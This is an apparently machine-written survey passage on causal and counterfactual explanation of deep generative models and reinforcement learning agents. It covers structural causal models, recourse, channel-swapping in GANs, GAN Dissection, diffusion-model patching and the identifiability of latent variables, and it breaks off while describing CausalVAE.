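# Causal and counterfactual explanations of deep generative models and reinforcement learning agents

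## What is being explained, and the causal ideas needed

A causal explanation of a machine-learning system accounts for its output by describing what would change if some part of the system, or of the world it deals with, were different. Researchers have built such explanations for deep generative models, which are neural networks that produce images or other data resembling the examples they learned from, and for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. It is hard to tell why either produces a given output. An agent outputs an action without a reason, and a generator computes an image from a list of unlabeled numbers. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2023) note in *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* that these numbers often lack any clear interpretation.

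### Generators and agents

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE. They suppose that every image x came about in two steps. Some process drew a vector z of unobserved numbers, the latent variables, from a simple distribution such as a bell curve centred on zero, and then drew x from a distribution that depends on z. A network called the decoder learns the step from z to x. Another network, the encoder, runs the opposite way: given an image, it puts out a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent variable, which together describe the codes the image could have come from. To get a single code the program draws random noise ε and computes z = μ + σε. Training adjusts both networks at once to maximise

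E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The left-hand term is large when the decoder can rebuild the image from its code. The right-hand term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution of the encoder's codes, q(z | x), differs from the simple starting distribution p(z), and training keeps this divergence small. Nothing in the formula ties one latent variable to hair colour and another to pose.

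A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns through a contest. Its generator G turns a random latent vector z into an image G(z), while a discriminator D looks at real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training improves D at this job and changes G so as to make the job harder, which Zhou and colleagues write as

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

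After training, the generator alone can make pictures. A basic GAN has no encoder, so finding the latent code for a photograph the generator didn't make requires searching for it or training another network. This matters because computing what would have happened in a particular case starts with recovering the hidden variables of that case.

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives a description of the current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The usual formal description is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a reward function and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. The agent's policy assigns each state an action or a probability for each action. In deep reinforcement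 learning, a neural network computes the policy. Learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts in full if it comes at the next step and as 8.1 if it comes two steps after that. Many algorithms also learn a function Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

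Because return adds up over time, an agent may take an action that looks pointless in the current state to gain reward ten steps later. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that explanation methods designed for classifiers therefore cannot be applied to agents unchanged. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain the whole policy, a stretch of behaviour, or a single action. It also reports that counterfactual methods remain under-represented in the field.

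### Structural causal models

Most of the work on both kinds of system borrows one formalism. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, define a structural causal model (SCM) as a set of assignments, one for each variable,

xᵢ := fᵢ(paᵢ, εᵢ),

together with a probability distribution for the ε terms. Here paᵢ stands for the variable's "parents", meaning its direct causes within the model. The term εᵢ is exogenous noise: everything else that affects xᵢ, which the model does not explain and which differs from case to case. The sign := marks a direction. Changing something on the right changes the left, and never the reverse. Drawing an arrow from every parent to its child gives the causal graph, which must contain no loops.

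An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. It replaces the variable's own equation in the model with that constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into the variable. Kaddour and colleagues use an espresso machine to illustrate how intervention differs from observation. A low barometer reading is good evidence that the pressure in the boiler is low, but breaking the barometer and forcing its needle to zero does not change the pressure. So p(y | x), the distribution of pressure y among cases where the reading happens to be x, differs from p(y | do(x)), the distribution of pressure when somebody sets the reading to x.

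Working out what would have happened in one particular case takes more than an intervention, because the answer has to take into account what did happen. The standard procedure has three steps, which a small example can show. In this example, the model contains the equation Y := 2X + U, where U is noise that averages zero over all cases, and one case has X = 1 and Y = 5.

1. *Abduction* works out the noise from the observation. Since 5 = 2·1 + U, this case has U = 3.
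2. *Action* performs the intervention, replacing whatever equation X had with X := 2.
3. *Prediction* runs the altered model with the recovered noise, which gives Y = 2·2 + 3 = 7.

Had X been 2, Y would have been 7 for this individual. Setting X to 2 across the whole population gives an average Y of 2·2 + 0 = 4, because the noise varies between individuals and averages to zero. Both numbers are correct, but only the 7 keeps this individual's noise value. *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2017) uses linear models of this sort because they yield exact formulas for such questions. In other models, several noise values may fit the same observation. Abduction then returns a probability for each of them, so the counterfactual answer is also a distribution.

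A causal quantity is identifiable if the available data, together with the stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. Kaddour and colleagues describe a doctor who gives an expensive treatment to very ill patients and a cheap one to healthier patients. The treatments work equally well, but the records show better outcomes for patients on the cheap one. If the records also include each patient's earlier health, and nothing else influences both treatment and recovery, an analyst can compare equally ill patients and find that the choice of treatment makes no difference. If earlier health is missing, more records of the same kind will not help. Questions about individuals are even harder to settle. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) shows that even with the right graph and no hidden common causes, several causal models can fit the same data and disagree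 about a single case.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Much of the literature on explaining AI systems uses the word for something that involves no SCM at all. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had in mind a person whom an automated system has turned down for a loan. Their model explanation tells the applicant that an income of £30,000 led to refusal and that with £45,000 the answer would have been yes. To find such statements they start from the real input x and look for another input x′ that minimises

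λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the trained model, y′ the output they want and d a measure of distance. They raise λ step by step until the model's output comes close enough to y′. The result is a minimal-change counterfactual, the nearest input that the model treats differently.

"Nearest" depends on the choice of d, and a different d can change which features the explanation alters. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race, then looked for the nearest inputs that would bring each prediction to the overall average. For one student with an above-average prediction, plain squared distance lowered the grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. Using absolute differences, each divided by the typical spread of its feature, left the grade average at 3.1 and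 lowered the exam score from 39 to 34.

The search uses only the model f and the distance d. It can evaluate f on any combination of inputs, including those no real person could have, and it has no information about how one input affects another. It therefore needs no causal model, but its result describes only f, not what would have happened to the applicant. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the variables as independent. They defend this choice by arguing that accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to lay people, and that independent changes suit a person checking a file for errors. For example, a wrong income figure in a bank's records does not alter the balance recorded next to it.

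The defence is weaker when the explanation serves as advice, which they also propose. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives a numerical example. A bank lends when salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000 and is refused. If only salary changes, the nearest acceptable applicant earns $100,000 and still has $25,000 in the bank. But suppose that people in this position save 30 per cent of their salary, so that balance := 0.3 × salary + U. Abduction gives U = $2,500 for this applicant. With a salary of $85,000, the balance would have been $28,000 and the score exactly $225,000. A raise of $10,000 would therefore have been enough, whereas the minimal-change counterfactual requires $25,000. That counterfactual also describes someone the applicant would not have become, because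 the same equation gives a balance of $32,500 at a salary of $100,000.

Here the minimal-change answer recommends more change than is needed, and in other cases it can fail completely. In another example from Karimi and colleagues, farmers move a rice paddy uphill because a yield model favours higher ground, but the temperature falls by about one degree for every 100 metres of altitude, and the cold may cancel the gain. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a minimal-change counterfactual leads, in general, to the situation it describes only if the variables acted upon do not affect other variables in the model, which is true of few real sets of features. The remedy is to compute the structural counterfactual by abduction, action and prediction, but this requires the savings equation or its equivalent, which the analyst is not given. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*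 (2020) therefore averages over a family of SCMs, so that the advice reflects some of the uncertainty about which equations are right.

The minimal-change search has a further problem with images. The nearest image that a classifier labels differently often looks identical to the original, differing only in tiny, scattered pixel changes that no camera would produce. Wachter and colleagues concluded that such counterfactuals were not yet reliable as explanations of image classifiers, since a counterfactual has to be a possible image as well as a close one. Methods that explain agents that play from screen images have the same problem.

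### The network and the world as causal systems

The loan example contains two systems that an analyst could describe causally. One is the bank's scoring rule, which the bank wrote and can look up. The other is how home-seekers save, which somebody had to assume. Explanations of generators and agents can likewise be about either kind of system, and it matters a good deal which one.

A neural network is a set of equations, each computing some numbers from others, with no loops unless the network is recurrent. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, therefore use the computational graph of a trained generator as its causal graph. The variables might be the channels of a hidden layer, each a grid of numbers produced by one learned filter. An intervention overwrites some channels, and the later layers then compute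 from the new values. The latent vector z serves as the exogenous noise, so overwriting a channel while keeping z fixed yields a counterfactual for that one image. If the generator made the image, z is known and doesn't have to be inferred by abduction. For an outside photograph, one must find a z that reproduces it, and Besserve and colleagues assume that the generator can be inverted.

Answers of this kind are about as secure as causal answers get, since anyone with the network can rerun the computation, but they apply only to the network. Suppose that overwriting certain channels turns the hair in a generated portrait grey and leaves the skin smooth. This shows how this generator builds portraits. It gives no information about what the same person would look like at seventy, because age affects both hair and skin in people.

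The equations that describe the world, or the process that produced a dataset, do not come with the data. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman name this as the main obstacle to counterfactual inference from observations, because neither the mechanisms nor the hidden properties of each case are known. Researchers assume or learn a graph, then fit equations to it. Kaddour and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind such models often can't be tested with the data at hand, and sometimes can't be tested with any data. VAEs and GANs can cause confusion because some studies explain them and others use them as tools. A VAE may, for example, be one learned equation inside an SCM of faces or brain scans, in which case its counterfactuals are only as good as that SCM.

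For agents, the split is between the policy and the environment. The policy network is code, so an analyst can feed it any state and see which action it outputs. The environment may also be code, such as a video game or a simulator that can restart from a saved position, but it may instead be a physical setting such as a hospital ward or a road. Even a perfectly known Markov decision process (MDP) does not determine structural counterfactuals. Its transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action, which is knowledge about interventions. To work out what would have followed a different action on one recorded occasion, with the randomness of that occasion held fixed, the analyst must add an assumption about how noise enters the transitions.

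The kind of question a user brings decides which of these ingredients the explanation needs.

| Question | Kind of method | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of a generator controls what? | Intervene on internal variables and compare the images | The network's own code |
| How do factors in the data affect one another? | Build a causal graph into the latent variables | A graph of the data, assumed or learned |
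| How would this image have looked had a factor been different? | Structural counterfactual: abduction, action, prediction | A graph and fitted equations, including the noise |
| What would make the agent act otherwise? | Minimal-change search for a nearby state | The policy, a distance, and a way to keep states realistic |
| What is this action for? | Trace the chain of effects that the action starts | A causal model of the environment |
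| Which other actions would have ended better? | Structural counterfactual of a recorded episode | Transition probabilities and an assumption about the noise |

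## Finding which parts of a trained image generator control what

Changing a latent variable and looking at the picture can show what the variable does, but generators draw their latent variables independently, while the properties people care about are often correlated, as skin and hair colour are in photographs of people. If one latent variable controlled only skin colour and another only hair colour, the generator would produce some combinations too often and others too rarely. Independence also doesn't determine a unique set of latent variables, as the next section explains. Besserve and colleagues therefore search the hidden layers for parts that control particular properties. All the channels of a hidden layer are computed from the same latent vector, so two groups of channels can vary together across images, and it may still be possible to change one group without the other.

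### Swapping channels between two images

The procedure for measuring what a group C of channels in one hidden layer does runs as follows.

1. Draw two latent vectors, z₁ and z₂, independently, and generate an image from each (Original 1 and Original 2).
2. Record what every channel of the layer puts out in both runs.
3. Build a mixture: the values from the second run for the channels in C, and the values from the first run for all the others.
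4. Feed the mixture into the remaining layers. The output is a hybrid image, a structural counterfactual of Original 1.
5. Repeat this with many pairs, and average the absolute difference between the hybrid and Original 1 at each pixel.

The result is the group's influence map,

IM(C) = E[ |Y(z₁; C ← v(z₂)) − Y(z₁)| ],

where Y(z₁) is Original 1, v(z₂) stands for the values that the channels in C took in the second run, and the average runs over both latent vectors. The formula takes absolute values because a swap may brighten a pixel in one face and darken it in another, and signed changes would cancel out. Averaging over the colour channels turns the map into a greyscale picture of where the group has its effect, and averaging over all pixels gives a single number for the size of the effect.

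A layer with 32 channels has more than four billion possible groups of channels, too many to try them all. Besserve and colleagues instead compute an influence map for each channel and use the maps to group the channels. They smooth each map with a small sliding window, then set the pixels above the map's 75th percentile to 1 and the rest to 0. Stacking the maps gives a matrix S with one row per channel and one column per pixel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates S by a product WH in which neither factor contains negative numbers. Each of the K rows of H is a template, a pattern of image locations, and W holds the weight of every template in every channel's map. The researcher chooses K by hand. Because templates can only be added, they tend to be parts of the image that add up to the whole. They assign each channel to the group whose template has the largest weight in that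 channel's map. Swapping an entire group then produces the final hybrids.

### When a swap is safe

A mixture combines values from two ordinary runs of the network, but no ordinary run may produce that combination. Suppose a layer has two channels, each of which outputs 0 or 1. If a separate latent bit sets each one, the network produces all four pairs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and any swap yields one of these. If both channels copy the same latent bit, the network produces only 00 and 11. Moving the second channel's value from an 11 run into a 00 run then makes the pair 01, which the later layers never received in training. Training put no constraint on the resulting picture, so it might look fine or be ruined.

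Besserve and colleagues call a group of channels modular if every value the group can take occurs with every value the other channels can take, so that the layer's possible outputs form a Cartesian product. For example, each of two binary channels is modular if the layer can produce 00, 01, 10 and 11, but not if it can produce only 00 and 11. They call an intervention faithful if the unaltered generator could have made every resulting image from some latent vector. Any change to a modular group is faithful if it keeps the group within its usual range. A group is guaranteed to be modular if it shares no latent variables with the remaining channels, but real generators seldom meet this condition. Many begin with a fully connected layer, which makes every later channel depend on every latent variable.

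The same vocabulary distinguishes two senses of disentanglement. A transformation of images, such as changing only the hair, is extrinsically disentangled if changing one latent variable produces it, and intrinsically disentangled if changing one group of internal variables does. Besserve and colleagues prove that an intervention on a group is faithful exactly when the transformation it causes is intrinsically disentangled with respect to that group. An unfaithful intervention may still be needed to put an object in front of a background it never appeared with in the training data, and such extrapolation is one of the method's goals. But the resulting image is weaker evidence of how the generator normally works.

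In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric version of the problem for channels with continuous values. If the outputs of two channels fill a disc of radius r around zero, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Combining the first channel's value from (r, 0) with the second channel's value from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Such a box is a Cartesian product, so the result amounts to the modularity condition again.

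Besserve and colleagues also prove that their grouping step can find the right modules in a toy network with K independent, uniformly distributed latent variables and one hidden layer. Each latent variable Zₖ drives its own group of hidden units through Vₖ = S(HₖZₖ), where S is an increasing function, and the image is the sum of the groups' contributions, Y = Σ WᵏVₖ. The coefficients are random, and each group influences at least one pixel that no other group does, as the background might at the border of a picture. Under these conditions, the groups are modular with probability 1. Given the exact influence maps, factorising their binary version recovers the groups uniquely, up to trivial changes such as reordering. The proof shows that the procedure finds modules of this kind if they exist, but it assumes most of what is in doubt about a real generator, including whether a trained network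 has such modules at all.

### Faces, birds and teddy bears

The first tests used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. In a β-VAE, which is a VAE with the Kullback–Leibler term multiplied by a constant β, there were three groups, one each for background, face and hair. Swapping the face group combined the facial features of Original 2 with the hair of Original 1 without a visible seam.

To justify using three groups, Besserve and colleagues randomly split the channels' maps into three parts and ran the clustering on two different pairs of parts, which had one part in common. With K = 3, more than 90 per cent of the shared channels were assigned to the same group in both runs, and the templates from the two runs had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical. Agreement fell considerably at K = 4. The factorisation was also more consistent than k-means, a standard clustering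 method. The groups at K = 3 are therefore reproducible, but they may not match anything a person would name.

For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, three groups were again the most stable choice for the same portraits. One group combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head, another covered the rest of the face, and the third covered the sides of the picture, including both hair and background. An influence map records where pixels change, but not what changes there. In portraits cropped so that every face sits in roughly the same place, location is a fair substitute for body part. But two channels that control the colour and length of the same hair would have similar maps, and a channel that controls the lighting would have no region of its own. The DCGAN hybrids still looked good, so a convincing hybrid does not prove that the group behind it corresponds to a concept.

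In BEGAN, a GAN that makes sharper and larger faces, swapping a group of channels in one layer had little noticeable effect, so Besserve and colleagues had to swap channels of the same group in two successive layers. One group then transferred hair, another the mouth, nose and contours of the eyes, and the third the eyelids and the shape of the face. BigGAN, which generates photographs of a thousand kinds of object from the ImageNet dataset and consists of twelve blocks of four convolutional layers each, also needed this stronger intervention. Besserve and colleagues attribute the need for two layers in BEGAN to its larger number of layers. Skip connections, which carry information around a layer, may also contribute, and BigGAN feeds the latent vector and the class label into every block. Information about Original 1 can therefore reach the picture by routes that a swap at one layer does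 not block.

With BigGAN, the two original images can belong to different classes. Hybrids of a cock and an ostrich kept nearly the same bird but changed the background. Crossing a teddy bear with a koala produced a teddy bear in a tree in one case and an animal with a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour in another, so the groups did not always separate object from background.

A teddy bear in a tree is a useful test for an image classifier, which should rely on the object rather than the surroundings. Besserve and colleagues showed three such hybrids to four well-known classifiers. ResNet-50 labelled all three "koala", NASNet recognised the teddy bear twice, and the other two recognised it once each. In a larger comparison, with swaps in the fifth and sixth blocks, Inception-ResNet did best. However, the score was the recognition rate for whichever of the two original classes the classifier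 recognised more often, so a classifier that relied on the tree could also have scored well. The test shows that classifiers label these images differently, but finding out which ones use the right evidence would require knowing which object each hybrid contains.

### Naming units with a segmentation network

In this method a person attaches names such as "hair" by eye, after the clustering. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, instead start from a vocabulary of 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of objects and 25 materials. A segmentation network, which is a separate model, uses this vocabulary to label each pixel of an image. They study GANs trained on photographs of rooms and churches. For each channel, or "unit", they enlarge its grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the places above a threshold. The unit's score for "tree", for example, is the area that is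 both marked and labelled "tree", divided by the area that is either. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, and it matched tables across different colours, materials and viewpoints. In a living-room generator with 14 convolutional layers, units that matched objects were common from the fourth layer to the seventh. The first layer's output had almost none, and units in the late layers matched edges, colours and materials.

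A unit that is active wherever there are trees need not cause them. Bau and colleagues therefore force a set of units off, by setting them to zero, and on, by setting them to their average value in places where the object is present. The average causal effect of the set U on a class c is

δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)],

where s measures how much of class c the segmentation network finds in the altered image. Since objects usually depend on several units, the researchers have to search for a good set. They give every unit a setting between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it, adjust all the settings by gradient descent to make δ large, and add a penalty that keeps most of them small. For the experiments they keep the top 20 of 512 units.

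Turning off 20 such units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but tables and chairs only shrank. Windows in bedrooms were just as hard to remove. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator treats chairs as essential to a conference room. Alternatively, more than 20 units may produce chairs, since one living-room generator had 65 units in a single layer that matched sofas. The effect of turning units on depended on the surroundings. Turning on 20 door units at one location on a building in a church scene produced a door whose size and style suited the building, but turning them on in the sky or on a tree produced no door. In those places, the change still spread to later layers of the network, but more weakly than it did on a building.

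The best evidence that such units matter comes from repairing artefacts. A person can identify 20 units associated with visible flaws in about ten minutes by looking at the images that activate each unit most. When Bau and colleagues turned these units off, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Turning off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges found the repaired images more realistic than the originals in 72.4 per cent of comparisons, against 49.9 per cent when random units were turned off.

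The method's findings depend on the segmentation network. Human annotators agreed on a description for 201 of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator. The automatic procedure gave 154 of these a confident label, and raters accepted 149 of the labels. The 47 it missed included a unit for the white bars above and below letterboxed pictures, for which the segmentation network has no label. The network also wrongly detected sky and ground in distorted bedrooms generated by an older GAN. Channel swapping doesn't require a fixed set of labels. It also uses activation values from a real run of the generator, whereas setting 20 units to zero together may create a combination of values that never occurs in normal use.

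### Intervening on the latent variables of an autoencoder

A VAE has an encoder, and Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, use it as the measuring instrument in place of pixels or a segmentation network. They draw a latent vector z and make a copy in which a fresh random value replaces the jth variable. They decode both into images, encode both images again, and compare the two codes. If h stands for decoding followed by encoding, the response of variable k to an intervention on variable j is

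M²ⱼₖ = ½ E[ |hₖ(z with zⱼ replaced) − hₖ(z)|² ].

When Mⱼⱼ is near 0, the encoder does not detect changes to zⱼ, which often means the decoder ignores that variable. When Mⱼⱼ is near 1, the encoder fully recovers the change. The entries with j ≠ k show whether changing one variable alters the encoder's estimate of another.

Leeb and colleagues applied this method to a β-VAE with 24 latent variables, using a set of computer-drawn scenes whose true properties are known. A purely statistical score linked variable 4 to the object's size because the two were correlated. But when they intervened on the variables, changing variable 20 altered both the size and the re-encoded value of variable 4, while changing variable 4 had no significant effect on variable 20. They conclude that variable 20 controls the size and is a cause of variable 4 in the learned process.

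The part of this conclusion about size is sound, since the decoder does draw a different size. The arrow from variable 20 to variable 4 only describes what happens when a code is decoded into an image and the image is encoded again. In the decoder itself, the latent variables have no causes, and setting one leaves the others unchanged. Leeb and colleagues explain that replacing a value can push the code away from the region where the codes of real images lie, and that re-encoding pulls it back, changing several variables. A change in another variable may therefore mean that the intervention was unfaithful. The method also changes one variable at a time, so it misses any property that depends on a combination of them. The experiments used small, simple images.

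### The same interventions in diffusion models

The leading image generators are now diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps, usually following a text prompt. The same network runs at every step, so an intervention has to specify the steps as well as the layer. One such intervention is activation patching, which *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) describes as running the model on two prompts and exchanging activations to see which components suffice to change the output. The paper also reviews earlier work on U-Nets, the convolutional networks inside many diffusion models. That work found that cross-attention layers, which take the prompt as input, bring in its content, while self-attention layers, which relate places in the image to one another, have more to do with the layout.

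The closest relative of the hybrid images comes from Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*. They study five diffusion models built on transformers, and in each layer they pick out the channels with the largest average values. Setting these to zero damaged the images badly, while zeroing an equal number of the smallest had little effect. They then generate two images from the same noise with different prompts and copy the large channels from the source run into the target run:

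X_new = X_target ⊙ (1 − m) + X_source ⊙ m,

where m is 1 for the chosen channels and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This is the mixture of Besserve and colleagues, repeated in several middle layers and at every step.

Swapping the channels across the whole picture did not combine the two images. In one model, FLUX.1-schnell, the result scored 98.0 for similarity to the source and 53.4 for similarity to the target, so the source had almost replaced the target. When Turri and colleagues restricted the swap to the region of the main subject, the scores were 71.2 for the source and 77.6 for the target. The chosen channels therefore did not represent the subject alone, and separating it from the rest of the picture depended in large part on the mask. A dozen channels were enough to locate the subject, but the best swaps copied 1,024 channels in four of the models and 512 in the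 fifth. *ActErase* (2026), which uses patching to remove unwanted concepts, similarly reports that replacing entire feature maps disturbs unrelated content and often lowers image quality, so it too confines the change to a mask.

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, look for the parts that control an attribute the user describes in words. They train a language model to answer questions about the finished image from the activations at an early step of Stable Diffusion 3.5. For prompts that differ in one attribute, such as a red door and a blue door, they use gradients to estimate how far each of 1,375 components moves the language model's answer from one colour to the other. Then they test the ranking by swapping the top components between the two runs. Swapping four components changed the attribute in 56 per cent of cases,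 and swapping 32 changed it in 86 per cent. The figures were 8 and 13 per cent for random components, and 33 and 60 per cent for components ranked using a model that was given the half-finished picture instead of the activations. The separate swapping test is a strength, because the estimates depend on a language model that could be wrong. However, another AI model judged whether the attribute had changed, without a check against human judgement, and the study covers only one generator and five attributes.

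Other work analyzes learned features instead of channels, because a concept may not correspond to any single channel. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) trains such autoencoders on blocks of the diffusion model SDXL Turbo and intervenes on the features. *CASL* (2026) also matches features to human-defined concepts, then intervenes along the matched directions to verify the effect, in the same order as *GAN Dissection*. *SharedSAE* (2026) derives how interventions on two successive blocks combine. If both have strength ε, their interaction contributes an effect of order ε², which is negligible for small changes. The interaction is not guaranteed to be small at full strength, so the effect of the two-layer swaps in BEGAN and BigGAN cannot be assumed to be the sum of two separate effects.

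### Swaps that mislead

An unfaithful intervention sometimes visibly damages the image. Yamamoto and colleagues found that swapping badly chosen components broke some images. Besserve and colleagues checked the BEGAN faces for damage by computing their FID from real photographs, scaled so that the unaltered faces scored 1. The three kinds of hybrid scored 1.02, 1.14 and 1.16, only slightly worse. But FID compares whole collections of images, so a few ruined faces among ten thousand hardly change it. In BigGAN, a classifier provided another rough check, since it spread its probability over more classes for a group whose hybrids were of poor quality.

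Inspecting images cannot reveal whether the network computed a good picture in an abnormal way. Grant and colleagues construct a tiny network to show how this happens. A positive score means class A, and natural members of class B score zero. When they add the average difference between the two classes to a class B input, the score turns positive, as it would if they had found the mechanism that distinguishes A from B. But for one of the two class B inputs, the entire score comes from a hidden unit that is off for every natural input. When they move the altered activations back into the natural range of class A, the effect disappears.

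Grant and colleagues also measured three common kinds of intervention on language models and found that all of them shifted activations away from their natural distribution. Such results can still be correct, because a shift that has no effect on later layers doesn't undermine a claim about the output. They recommend that experimenters report how far their interventions depart from natural activations, and repeat the interventions in varied contexts. They also suggest checking whether an intervention activates units that are normally inactive. For hybrid images, this means comparing activations in the layers after the swap with those in the same layers during ordinary runs, which is easy because the experimenter already has the network.

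Even when a group of channels passes all these checks, its role has been shown only for that one trained network. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, point out that generative models can produce the same distribution of images with completely different internal mechanisms. The training images therefore do not determine the modules, and a second generator trained on the same portraits may have different ones, as the β-VAE and DCGAN did. They argue that this makes it hard to certify a generator's behaviour by examining it after training. They favour building models whose latent variables have a fixed meaning from the start, which requires either restricting the form of the model or collecting richer data from different environments.

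## Building a causal graph into the latent variables

A designer who wants latent variables with fixed meanings must also decide how they relate to one another. The standard test images show a pendulum, a light and the shadow that the pendulum casts. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CausalVAE*, made about 7,000 of them with a simulator, which samples the pendulum's angle and the light's position independently, then computes the shadow's position and length from them. These four properties describe the whole picture, but the two shadow properties are effects of the other two. As with skin and hair colour, giving each property its own independent latent variable would produce mismatches, in this case shadows that do not fit the pendulum and the light. A VAE can avoid such pictures if each latent variable stands for a mixture of properties, but then no variable controls the shadow alone.

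Giving the model the four properties of every training image as labels does not remove the conflict. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, prove this for models that minimise

L_gen + λ L_sup.

The training loss is L_gen + λL_sup. L_gen measures how far the generator's images, paired with their latent codes, are from real images paired with the codes the encoder gives them. L_sup measures how badly the codes match the labels. A disentangled encoder gives real images correlated codes, because the properties themselves are correlated. Independent latent variables cannot reproduce that correlation, so L_gen cannot fall below some positive number a. An entangled encoder can bring L_gen down to zero, but it increases the label error by some amount d. The entangled solution is sure to have the lower total loss whenever λd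 < a. If a = 0.2 and d = 0.05, for example, this holds for any λ below 4. Shen and colleagues note that nobody can estimate this threshold in a real application, and that a very large λ makes the generator hard to train.

### Why images alone do not determine the latent variables

Without labels the position is worse, even if the true factors are independent. Take a model in which z₁ controls an object's size and z₂ its colour, both drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

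w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These two variables are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A decoder that computes z from w and then draws the image produces the same images with the same probabilities, but changing w₁ changes both size and colour.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for any set of two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to remix them so that every new variable depends on every old one and the distribution stays the same. A method that has only the images cannot distinguish a model with the original variables from one with the remixed variables, so its representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled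 Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinite data, but leaves out any structure in real data that might lead training towards one solution. The theorem covers only independent latent variables, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

They also tested how much luck matters in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image collections with known factors, using six methods that encourage independence, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59 per cent, which leaves 41 per cent to the random seed. Some runs separated the factors, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those runs without labels. When they chose settings using one score on one collection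 and tested them using a different score on another collection, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly selected one in only 54.9 per cent of trials.

Moran and Aragam trace the difficulty to factor analysis, a statistical model in which the data are a linear function of the factors, x = Bz + noise. For any rotation matrix P, the coefficients BP and the factors Pᵀz fit the data equally well. One solution is to restrict the coefficients. If each factor has at least two "anchor features", measurements that depend on that factor alone, a rotation that mixes the factors destroys this pattern. In the proof by Besserve and colleagues, the pixels that only one group of channels influences play a similar role. Another solution is to assume that the factors are independent but do not follow bell curves, since rotating such factors makes them dependent. This works for linear models but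 not for neural decoders, because the theorem of Locatello and colleagues also applies to uniformly distributed factors.

Labels resolve this more directly. If every image is labelled with the object's size and colour, the analyst can discard w₁ because it matches neither label. However, somebody must know the factors in advance and annotate them.

Data from several environments can replace some of this annotation, especially if experiments created the environments. Moran and Aragam describe Perturb-Seq, in which biologists disable, weaken or activate a chosen gene and record the activity of many genes in each cell. Suppose an experiment shifts only the size of the object. This changes one variable in the description z but both variables in w, so an analyst who assumes that each experiment acts on one factor can reject w. Experiments also help determine the direction of arrows, since forcing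 z₁ to a new value changes z₂ only if z₁ is a cause of z₂. An experiment doesn't have to fix a variable's value, however. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025) builds on a VAE for "soft" interventions, which change how a variable responds to its causes. That VAE places no structural restriction on how the latent variables produce the data. Rotating or recolouring an image can also count as an intervention, but such edits don't show how ageing affects hair, so models of faces mostly rely on labels.

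### CausalVAE: a graph between the encoder and the decoder

CausalVAE inserts a structural causal model between the encoder and decoder of a VAE, with one latent variable for each labelled concept. It processes an image in four steps.

1. The encoder turns the image into exogenous noise ε, with one number per concept.
2. The causal layer solves z = Aᵀz + ε, which gives z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ε. The entry Aⱼᵢ of the matrix A is the strength of the arrow from concept j to concept i, and 0 means there is no arrow.
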